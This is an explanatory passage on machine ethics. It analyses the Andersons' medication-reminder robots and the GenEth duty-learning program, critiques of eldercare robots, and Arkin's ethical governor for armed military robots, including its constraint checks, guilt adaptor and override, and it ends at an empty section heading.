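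The following example timeline uses invented figures. A doctor prescribes a medicine for 10:00. She enters a maximum harm of 1, which would take four hours to occur, and a maximum benefit of 2, which the patient would lose over eight hours. Suppose the harm at stake, *h*, and the benefit at stake, *b*, rise steadily from zero. Notifying scores (*h*, *b*, −1) and not notifying scores (−*h*, −*b*, 1), so the difference is always (2*h*, 2*b*, −2). The robot gives its reminder at 10:00 and the patient refuses.

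| Time | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Notify minus do not notify | Preferable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, −2) | Do not notify |
| 11:00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5, −2) | Do not notify |
| 12:00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 1, −2) | Tie |
| 13:00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | (1.5, 1.5, −2) | Notify |

At noon, each action satisfies a clause when the program compares it with the other, so they tie. Just after noon, only notifying the doctor satisfies one, so the robot does this while half of the harm can still be avoided.

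The doctor's estimates affect when the robot notifies her as much as the principle does. If she had entered two hours for the harm instead of four, the robot would have contacted her an hour earlier. If missing this medicine could do no harm, the robot would wait until 16:00, when the lost benefit clause becomes true. If the maximum benefit were also only 1, the benefit difference could never exceed 2, and the robot would never notify anyone.

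The scale for harm also has only one level above zero, so a missed dose that causes a headache and one that kills the patient both have a maximum harm of 1. The robot can distinguish them only by how quickly the harm occurs.

Anderson and Anderson also imagine how a more capable version would spend a day in an assisted living facility. The robot offers a resident a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, but he is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this because little is at stake. By the time it reminds him again, a doctor has said that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. When he ignores it, the robot explains the problem, gets no answer and finds a nurse.

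### What changes when the program acts

EthEl's overseer supplies the medical facts in advance, but the robot must recognise for itself when a patient has refused. This can be difficult because a patient who says "later" may mean it, may forget the question, or may want the robot to go away.

EthEl also assumes that its patient is a competent adult, and its numerical rule for notifying the overseer has no equivalent of MedEthEx's full autonomy clause. MedEthEx accepts the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, but EthEl would notify the overseer because the refusal could lead to harm.

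This difference is easier to defend than it first appears, because notifying a doctor doesn't override the patient, and the robot can't make him take the medicine. EthEl decides only when a refusal deserves a doctor's attention. The doctor still has to answer MedEthEx's harder question of whether to accept the refusal, which means finding out why the patient refused and judging whether his decision is fully autonomous.

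The assumption that patients are competent doesn't suit everyone who needs reminders. Autominder's designers wanted to help people with memory impairment, some of whom may not understand or remember what they are refusing. For such a patient, respecting a refusal for several hours may mean respecting a decision he never really made. An overseer could enter shorter times to get an earlier warning, but this would work around the principle, which doesn't account for doubts about competence.

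The Andersons limited the robot in two other ways. They thought machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. They also had the program learn its principle during software design and then fixed the result in the robot's code, so the robot did not keep revising its ethics with patients.

### The Nao demonstration

In 2010 the Andersons announced that they had put the principle into a Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Buckley and Eckhardt (2010) describe it as toddler-sized in *The ethical robot*. It could find a patient who needed a reminder, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer if necessary.

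The Andersons believed the reminder robot was the first to use an ethical principle to decide what to do. Their claim is plausible, but the robot had only a few options, such as reminding the patient, waiting, or accepting a refusal. They distinguished it from a full version of EthEl, which would need a more complicated principle to cover errands, distressed residents and its own battery.

The Andersons also had a larger goal, which Scientific American illustrates with two residents who both want the television remote at 11:00. A robot gives it to the one who missed her favourite programme the day before and explains to the other why this is fair. They admitted that this was still theoretical. The Nao's principle could not settle the argument, because none of its three duties concerns fairness between two people.

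### GenEth and the search for the right duties

A robot with a wider range of jobs needs more duties than MedEthEx's three, and its designers may not know in advance what those duties are. In 2011 the Andersons published a method for finding them through a dialogue with ethicists. They developed the method into a program, GenEth, which they describe in detail in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014).

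An ethicist enters a dilemma and two possible actions. She then adds a case, says which action is right, and lists the ethically relevant features and the degree to which each is present or absent. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise it if it is present in the worse action or absent from the better one.

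GenEth also checks for contradictions. If two cases have the same features to the same degree, the same kind of action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. If the ethicist gives contradictory answers and stands by both, she must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale for an existing one. The program shows where her description is incomplete but doesn't identify the missing consideration.

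In the main example, a car can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should leave him alone. The relevant features are preventing a collision, staying in lane, and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on these and leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1), so the difference in favour of leaving him alone is (0, 0, 2).

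GenEth learns from its cases in the same way as MedEthEx. After this one, the rule is Δautonomy ≥ −1. In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take control. The difference is now (0, 2, −2), which the old rule would reject. The new rule prefers an action if either of these is true:

- Δstaying in lane ≥ 1
- Δstaying in lane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

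Other cases added new duties. In one, a driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital, which led the ethicist to include the speed limit and the risk of harm to people. In another, a driver begins to brake for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind would hit him. This case required a wider scale for harm and collisions.

To evaluate the rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They called this an "Ethical Turing Test", after Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%, and on each question a majority of the ethicists chose the same answer as GenEth.

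One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases used to train GenEth. On those questions, agreement mostly shows that other ethicists share the judgements used to train the program, and is little evidence of how well its rules generalise.

The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, which is MedEthEx's dilemma. The Andersons pointed out that a machine is less likely to work alone there because the subject is so sensitive. The ethicists agreed more clearly about medication reminders, which supports the Andersons' choice of a narrower job for the robot. But the test covered only what ethicists thought the robot should do, not whether it would recognise the situation correctly.

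### A robot with six possible actions

The Andersons used GenEth to develop duties for a robot that does more than give reminders. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list its six actions:

| Action | When the robot might choose it |
|---|---|
| Charge | Its battery is low |
| Remind | It is time for a medicine |
| Engage | The patient has not moved for a certain time |
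| Warn | The patient refuses medicine or does not respond to the robot |
| Notify | The patient has not responded well to a warning |
| Seek task | The robot has nothing else to do |

If a patient refuses his medicine, the robot warns him that it will contact the overseer. This gives him a chance to take the medicine or respond before it sends the message.

The robot first turns sensor data and earlier inputs into ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "refused medication" and "ignored warning". It feeds these into a decision tree, a series of branching questions, to score every action on seven duties. It then ranks the actions by comparing them in pairs using its learned principle, and carries out the top one. It can repeat this about ten times a second, so it can respond quickly to changes in the room.

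The project's ethicist influences the robot's choices by helping determine the principle and by providing the examples from which the program learns its decision tree. Even with a good principle, the robot can choose badly if it misperceives its surroundings or if the tree gives an action the wrong scores.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives the scores for one situation, apparently when a reminder is due. The robot chose to remind the patient. Every action scored 0 on three duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction, and preventing long periods of immobility), so only the other four affected the choice.

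| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Remind minus this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | (2, −1, 0, 1) |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | (2, −1, 0, 2) |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, −2, 0) |

Engaging the patient can't rank first, because reminding him is better for keeping commitments and no worse for anything else. Notifying the overseer can't rank first either, because warning the patient interferes less with his autonomy and scores the same on everything else.

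Warning the patient does slightly more than reminding to keep the robot ready, but it breaks a commitment and interferes with the patient. Charging does much more for readiness, but it is much worse for keeping commitments. Looking for another task is better for doing good, but it also conflicts with keeping a commitment. The robot chose to remind the patient, so it gave that commitment priority over readiness and doing good, at least at these levels.

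Adding up the scores would not have produced this choice, because Charge, Remind and Seek task would tie at −1. The designers needed the learned principle, or some other ranking of the duties, to choose among the three.

Surprisingly, reminding the patient gets −1 for doing good to him, the same as charging the battery, so its advantage over charging comes entirely from keeping a commitment. This may be a sensible way to describe a routine dose when no harm is yet at stake, but it means that understanding the robot's behaviour requires studying how the ethicist assigned the scores as well as the principle that compares them.

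The Andersons had argued that explicit principles would let a machine justify its actions. But Liao and colleagues, who include both Andersons, admit that the existing version could not explain its choices because much of the relevant knowledge was implicit. They propose turning the scores, the principle and the possible actions into formal arguments that can defeat one another. The robot could then explain a choice by identifying the argument that supports it and the ones that defeat the alternatives.

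Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that they ran the system both in a simulation and on a physical robot. These tests show that the procedure can control a machine, not just answer questions on paper. But neither the tests nor the ethicists' questionnaire was a trial with patients, which would have to measure whether people took their medicine, whether they felt pestered, and how often the robot called a doctor unnecessarily.

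### Objections to robot care

Some critics object to robot care even if the robot makes good decisions. They worry that robots will leave old people with less human company, treat them like children, or deceive them by imitating human feelings. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, think better engineering can't solve these problems, and leave them to families and society.

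EthEl's defenders can partly answer the objection that the robot could leave residents with less human company. The Andersons imagine it assisting staff and fetching a nurse when a resident is in distress. Autominder's designers hoped to help people live at home for longer, which many would prefer to living in an institution. However, these replies depend on how a facility's managers use the time the robot saves. If they employ fewer nurses, residents may lose company even if the robot makes every decision correctly.

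The later robot's duty to avoid a lack of interaction doesn't solve this problem, because the robot can satisfy the duty by talking to the patient itself. A day without human contact could therefore score well. A designer who cared about human contact would need to make it a separate duty, and the robot would need some way to tell when a person had visited.

Older people have mixed views. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot programmed for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all interviewees thought such robots could help with loneliness, but many worried about patronising or infantilising language. The study was small, and participants met the robot but did not live with it. Still, it suggests that whether carebots infantilise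 people depends partly on how they talk, which engineers can change.

Respess and colleagues' worry that robots might mislead people by displaying human traits is harder to dismiss. Their own robot uses body language and recognises emotions. A medicine-reminder robot needs such traits less, because it can give the time, the medicine and the reason for a reminder without pretending to care about the patient. But the Andersons used a humanoid robot and called EthEl "she", so they did not entirely avoid the problem.

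Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, accepts that care robots may need to make ethical decisions but objects to how the Andersons' system makes them. She argues that the system relies on ethics experts whose authority is doubtful, that its three principles leave out values such as privacy and dignity, and that its rules don't adapt to the individual patient.

GenEth partly answers the complaint about missing values, because an ethicist can use it to add duties. But the later robot's seven duties still don't include privacy. The complaint about individual patients is more serious. Suppose two people have been sitting still for the same length of time. One is afraid of falling ill alone and welcomes a robot that checks on her, but the other finds the checks annoying. If the robot has the same perceptions of both, it will treat them the same way, even though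 one of its duties is to respect their autonomy.

Misselhorn would start by asking older people, their relatives and caregivers which values matter to them. The robot would then present each user with situations, build a profile from the answers, and keep adjusting it as the user comments on its decisions. People's stated preferences can be distorted, for example when an old person feels he doesn't deserve treatment, so she suggests discussing such problems in focus groups and interviews.

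Misselhorn's proposal would suit patients better than a fixed ranking of duties, but it also makes the robot harder to check. A patient who strongly values autonomy might teach it never to contact his doctor. Designers would still have to decide when the robot should contact the doctor anyway, and that decision could rely on the expert judgement she wanted to limit.

### Care robots outside the laboratory

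Ramanayake and Nallur found no evidence that commercial eldercare robots could reason about ethics. The products they discussed included Obi, which helps people eat; the therapeutic companion Paro; and Pepper, which people can use for video calls. Their claim was the starting point for a set of test cases, not the result of a systematic survey, so it doesn't prove that no such robot existed. They suspected that manufacturers had no agreed standard to work towards.

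In one of their seven test cases, taken from the Andersons' work, a robot must decide whether to tell a doctor or care worker that a patient hasn't taken his medicine. Others involve problems that EthEl's duties don't cover. In one, a monitoring robot follows a patient to the door of a bedridden neighbour's room. If it goes in, its camera invades the neighbour's privacy, but if it stays outside, it can't tell whether the patient is well. The robot could wait for as long as such visits usually last before entering, or call a care worker.

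Ramanayake and Nallur point out that an unnecessary call can take a care worker away from someone who needs help more. EthEl's notification rule doesn't account for this, because it is based only on the patient who has refused medicine. Calling for help a little too readily may be a serious nuisance on a ward of thirty patients, even if it is harmless with one.

Unlike EthEl, the current robot ElliQ is meant to provide companionship. Berlinger (2026) writes that Intuition Robotics designed it for socially isolated people growing old alone at home. Robots of this kind use large language models to interact through speech, and they may also use light, movement or touch. Berlinger asks whether an older person's relationship with such a robot can be authentic, which brings back the worry about deception.

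The description of ElliQ shows that a care robot can now have a much wider range of behaviour than the Andersons' robot, which chose among six actions. An ethicist could inspect the score for each of those actions, but a companion that holds open-ended conversations can say things that no designer has listed or scored in advance. The description doesn't establish whether ElliQ weighs harm against autonomy when someone refuses medicine, and one product can't represent the whole market.

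## The ethical governor for armed military robots

Most of EthEl's mistakes would delay a dose or send a doctor an unnecessary message. In the same years, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was working on armed robots, whose mistakes could kill people. His ethical governor checks a proposed lethal action against encoded constraints before the robot can carry it out. Some of the constraints come from the laws of war, the international rules that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may use its weapons on a given mission.

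Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant, according to Communications of the ACM. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), gives two aims: to find out what people think of lethal robots, and to build an artificial "conscience" that would limit what such a robot can do. He set out the design in a 117-page report in 2007. In its conclusion, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin calls his work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In 2009 he and his students described prototypes that ran in simulation.

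### Why robots might behave better than soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them. He argues that the robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives.

His main reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure that may be carrying a weapon risks his life by waiting to find out. A robot can wait, move closer or even let the figure shoot at it, because its commander loses only a machine if it is destroyed.

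Robots also don't act from fear, anger or frustration. Arkin thinks they can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to notice only information that fits what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His other reasons depend more on future technology. He expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources in less time. A robot in a team with soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might discourage them.

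Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a member of their unit for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
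| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

The link with anger supports Arkin's argument, since a robot has no anger to act on. But the survey included no robots, so it can't show that a robot would do better in the same place. Arkin also lists other explanations for war crimes, including unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy. A robot without emotions may still kill the wrong people if its orders are vague or it can't tell who the enemy is.

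Some of Arkin's evidence could count against him. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how the interviewer, S. L. A. Marshall, reached these figures. Arkin treats the low firing rate as a sign of how hard it is to train people to fight. But if many people are reluctant to kill, that reluctance probably also protects some civilians, and an army that replaces soldiers with robots loses that protection.

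Arkin reports that in his own opinion survey, 56% of participants objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare or covert operations, and 66% wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical participant was a man in his twenties or thirties who already had a positive attitude towards robots, so the survey doesn't represent the public, but a dislike of technology is unlikely to explain the objections.

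The survey also found that 69% of respondents thought robots would make it easier to start wars. If they are right, robots could kill fewer civilians in each battle but more overall. Arkin mostly sets this problem aside, because his argument is about how armies fight, not why they go to war.

### The four components

A robot of the kind Arkin had in mind already has a planner, which works out how to carry out its mission, and a controller, which turns what its sensors detect into actions. Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, list the four components that he added:

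- the ethical governor, which can stop a lethal action after the controller has proposed it
- ethical behavioural control, which builds constraints into the controller so that it doesn't propose unlawful attacks in the first place
- the ethical adaptor, which restricts the robot's weapons after it has done unexpected harm
- the responsibility advisor, which tells the operator what the robot may do and records that he accepts responsibility for it

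Ethical behavioural control seems to have been the least developed of the four components. Arkin's final report describes working versions of the other three but not of this one. In the governor's tests, the controller proposed attacking every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could provide restraint. This was convenient for testing a veto, but a robot in the field would be safer with both components, because an error in the governor would then matter less.

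Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, define the governor's job formally. Let *P* be the set of all the robot's possible responses, and let *P*(l-unethical) be the set of lethal responses that are unethical. For every response ρ that the robot carries out, the governor must ensure that:

ρ ∉ *P*(l-unethical)

If the controller proposes a response from the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with an acceptable one or with the null response, ø, in which the robot does nothing. It also notifies the operator and the planner. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

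### How the governor checks an attack

The governor stores each rule as a constraint with seven fields. The example here protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Shows whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Gives the source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Shows whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
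| Brief description | Names the rule for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Gives the text behind the rule | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Groups rules so that the governor can apply them in order | Not given in the published example |
| Logical form | States the conditions that the program tests | The robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

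A prohibition forbids a lethal action and can come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. An obligation requires a lethal action and comes only from the rules of engagement. One obligation in the prototype required the robot to attack enemy convoys. The governor permits an attack only if no active prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan chose this stricter standard in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* because it helps establish who is responsible. Someone has to write each obligation, and an operator has to accept it, before the robot can use it as a reason to kill.

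The robot keeps constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory for every mission, and two people must give permission to change them. It keeps constraints for a particular mission in short-term memory. Each time the controller proposes an action, the governor derives a new set of factual statements from sensors, maps and mission data and compares them with both kinds of constraints. One such statement might be that the target is inside a kill zone, the area where the mission allows attacks.

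Before the governor considers a target, someone must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. It then makes four checks in order:

1. **Identification.** The robot's perceptual system gives a measure of how certain it is that the target is a combatant. This must reach a threshold that people set before the mission. If it doesn't, the robot may not attack but can look for more evidence.
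2. **Prohibitions.** If any prohibition is true, the robot holds its fire, reports the problem and makes a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take him prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** If no obligation is true, the robot holds its fire and continues its mission.
4. **Proportionality.** The robot looks for a way to attack that keeps the expected harm to civilians and their property acceptably low for the importance of the target. If it finds none, it doesn't attack.

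The prototype applied these rules with ordinary logic. Arkin and colleagues thought deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, would suit health care better than warfare, because the laws of war and rules of engagement already state fairly clearly what they forbid and require.

The second check can miss a violation because a prohibition blocks an attack only if the robot has the facts that trigger it. Suppose a village has a small cemetery that isn't on the robot's map, and the robot doesn't recognise the graves in its camera images. The governor never receives the information that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition isn't triggered and the attack passes the check. A more cautious design would require evidence that no protected site was nearby, but it would probably refuse many lawful attacks.

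### Collateral damage, and two simulated missions

For the fourth check, a component called the collateral damage estimator searches the available weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. For each position that would work, it checks the prohibitions again, because a blast can reach a protected building some distance from the target. It then estimates the casualties and structural damage and keeps the position that would cause the least. If even that position would cause too much, it tries a less effective weapon.

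The team invented figures for each weapon. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

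How much collateral damage the robot may cause depends on the target's military necessity, which has five levels. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. The team called these values hypothetical as well.

The simplest simulation was based on a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. A simulated drone finds enemy soldiers in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and its controller proposes an attack. The first check succeeds because the robot has identified the target, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the attack is prohibited. The governor blocks it and reports the responsible constraint to the planner, so that the human commander can also find out the reason.

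In a second mission, which tested the whole procedure, the drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs and finds an enemy convoy inside another kill zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The drone has identified the convoy, no prohibition protects the convoy itself, and the obligation to attack convoys applies. Three of the four checks therefore succeed, and permission to attack depends on the fourth, proportionality.

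The estimator first considers the bomb. It rejects one release position because the blast would cause structural damage to the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. The apartment building has no such protection, but damaging it would do more harm than the convoy's importance allows. The estimator keeps searching until it finds a position that spares both buildings. Anyone in the taxi might still die, but the mission allows limited collateral damage, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

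Arkin and colleagues wanted the governor to follow Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible, as well as to avoid aiming at civilians. But the estimator starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable one. Here it accepted the bomb, so it did not evaluate a Hellfire, which in these figures harms noncombatants only within 20 feet and would probably have spared the taxi.

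The argument for the bomb is that it is more likely to destroy the convoy. One bomb has a 90% chance, while firing all four missiles has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, if each has an independent 20% chance. Someone has to decide whether the extra 31 percentage points are worth the lives of the people in the taxi. That decision is built into the order in which the program tries the weapons, so an operator who read only the constraints would not see it.

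The simulations tested whether the software applies its rules correctly to the facts it receives. The software did so in the situations its designers had chosen. The simulations didn't test whether a real drone could recognise a funeral, notice people in a taxi or predict the effects of a bomb, because the simulator and the team's invented figures supplied that information.

### What simulated guilt can change

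The adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains that he chose guilt because psychologists think it can lead people to change their behaviour constructively. The robot's guilt is a number rather than a feeling, and the adaptor takes away weapons as the number rises.

After an attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from other sources, such as commanders on the ground. It compares the result with the governor's estimate from before the attack. If the actual damage is greater by more than a set amount, the adaptor adds guilt according to a formula adapted from a psychological model:

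guilt added = *a* × (β − θ)

β = Σ (weight × amount of each kind of harm) + τ

Here *a* depends on the mission's military necessity, θ is a guilt threshold that people set for each robot, and τ comes from the operator, whose criticism can also raise the robot's guilt. In the prototype, *a* was 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The formula counts four kinds of harm:

| Harm | Weight |
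|---|---|
| Each friendly casualty | Infinite |
| Each noncombatant casualty | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated unmanned helicopter carrying GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun on a mission of medium necessity. It bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian deaths and no excessive structural damage. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The team scored each of the two underestimates as one unit and left θ and τ out of the sum:

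0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This raises the robot's guilt value above the threshold for its bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Its guilt value reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon, though the robot can still fly reconnaissance.

The team chose the weights arbitrarily, so the structure of the calculation matters more than the exact numbers. The two deaths add only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and almost all the rest comes from the robot's failure to predict the damage. If the robot had predicted the deaths correctly and the governor had permitted them, the robot's own assessment would have added no guilt. The guilt score therefore measures something closer to surprise than to remorse. The same attack would add only 38.5 points on a mission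 of high necessity, so the robot would keep its weapons longest on the missions where the governor already tolerates the most damage.

During a mission, the adaptor can only raise the robot's level of guilt and disable its weapons. Only an operator can lower the guilt or re-enable a weapon. The adaptor can't relax a prohibition, add a target, raise its own limits or rewrite the governor. It also doesn't correct the faulty estimate, so the helicopter still estimates blast damage poorly on its second attack, though it uses a smaller weapon.

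Arkin also designed a way for the robot to learn between missions. After the robot came back, people would review what had gone wrong, which could lead to new prohibitions in its constraint set. The team had not built this part. They planned for the system to explain any change to the operator before the next mission and to make no learned changes during a mission.

The design comes closest to self-modification, though not very close, in letting the robot's rules change as a result of its experience. The rules could change only between missions and in a form that people could read, and the change Arkin and colleagues describe makes them more restrictive. They also mentioned that a future version might set some of the adaptor's parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They didn't develop this idea, and parameters learned this way would be harder to inspect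 than a new prohibition.

### The responsibility advisor and the override

Arkin and colleagues wanted a person to accept responsibility for the robot before each mission. The operator logs in with his name, military ID number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks these details. He selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The advisor then shows him the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and he must accept each one. It also shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

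The team tested this by having an experimenter pretend to be a new user. The advisor showed all the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions, one of them the Taliban funeral. This established that the screens worked. Later experiments would have to test whether operators read them carefully or clicked through without reading.

The operator can also override the governor while the robot is in the field. The final permission to fire depends on the governor's decision and on whether the override is on:

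| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | The robot can fire |
| Fire | On | The robot cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately without giving a reason, but forcing an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, who must each send a separate coded message. The advisor shows the operator every prohibition he would violate and the reason for it, and he must acknowledge each one. The team recommended warning him again and requiring a second trigger pull if the violation still exists when he fires.

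When an override permits firing, the system also logs it and immediately notifies higher authorities, who later review whether it was appropriate. The message would also go to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues hoped that operators would think harder if they knew that lawyers would hear about the override immediately. An operator who restores weapons that the adaptor has switched off would likewise have to accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

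They took the justification for the override from Walzer, who allowed leaders to override the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". But they didn't recommend using it and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the robot could err only by not firing. That seems the better choice, since the system's purpose is to enforce the law and a commander facing a catastrophe will usually have other weapons.

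The override in the table is also technically dangerous because it reverses whatever the governor decides. An operator might turn it on to stop an attack on a convoy. If the convoy then drives up to a hospital, the governor withdraws its permission to fire, but an override that is still on reverses that refusal and the robot can fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software rechecks it whenever the governor's decision changes. Separate commands for stopping and permitting an attack would be safer than one switch that does both.

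### Telling civilians from combatants

All of these components depend on the robot correctly recognizing what its sensors detect. Arkin and colleagues admit that identifying targets accurately enough was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They assumed engineers would eventually solve the problem, because robots can have more kinds of sensors than people and process far more data.

Better sensors would help a robot identify a tank in a desert, but they would help less with a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his animals, or a fighter who has dropped his weapon and is trying to surrender. Whether these people are lawful targets depends on what they are doing and why, which may be unclear even in a sharper image.

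Arkin's best reply is that a robot can hold its fire when it is uncertain, because it doesn't have to protect itself. This is a real advantage over a frightened soldier, but it only helps if the software detects the uncertainty. If the software is 95% confident that a farmer is a fighter, and the threshold for the mission is 90%, the governor will treat him as one, even though the robot has no need to defend itself. The governor therefore needs confidence values that are accurate in the places where the robot fights, which is much harder to establish than good average performance in tests.

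### Judging proportionality

The laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. They don't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a convoy, for example, so commanders have to judge each case. A robot needs something like a table of acceptable harm for each kind of target, and critics can reasonably doubt whether any such table would be adequate.

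Arkin and colleagues reply that the governor evaluates more weapons and firing positions than a typical soldier would. This is plausible, and it could save lives. In the convoy mission, for example, a person in a hurry might miss the one position that spares both buildings. But proportionality also requires a limit on acceptable harm, and the governor bases that limit on a necessity level that people assign. If a commander marks every target as level 5, the governor will permit high collateral damage every time and report no violation.

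People therefore still make the difficult moral judgement, as perhaps they should, but they make it before the mission, for a whole class of targets, without seeing the taxi. A soldier on the spot can decide that a particular convoy isn't worth attacking that day, whereas the governor can withhold fire for such a reason only if someone has foreseen it and encoded it.

### Assigning responsibility

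The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because someone must be responsible for any war crime they commit, and it would be unfair to blame the commanding officer for what such a machine did. His objection would stand even if robots could one day tell war crimes from lawful force, a possibility he was willing to grant.

Arkin and colleagues reply that militaries already use partly autonomous weapons, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and most people don't consider these unethical. They also think Sparrow overlooks the possibility of building ethical rules into the robot. If people write the rules, translate them into code and accept them one by one, the robot's action can be traced back to a person.

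Andreas Matthias raised a related problem about machines that learn. Their operators can't predict what they will do, so it seems unjust to hold the operators responsible. Arkin has a stronger answer here because he designed the robot to avoid this problem. Its ethical components don't use machine learning that people can't inspect, and its rules don't change during a mission. Matthias himself accepted that people can check and correct a machine whose facts and rules are in symbolic form.

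The reply works for the robot's rules but not for its other parts. Suppose the operator reads and understands every constraint and types his name, and then a fault in the vision software makes the robot mistake a wedding party for a group of fighters. The record shows that the operator accepted responsibility, but he had no way to find the fault. Sparrow would say that blaming the operator is exactly the injustice he had in mind. Investigators can use the advisor's record to decide whom to question first, but the record can't make it fair to blame that person.

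Arkin and colleagues conceded that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility, and pointed out that courts often struggle to assign blame for war crimes committed by people.

### Killing without emotion

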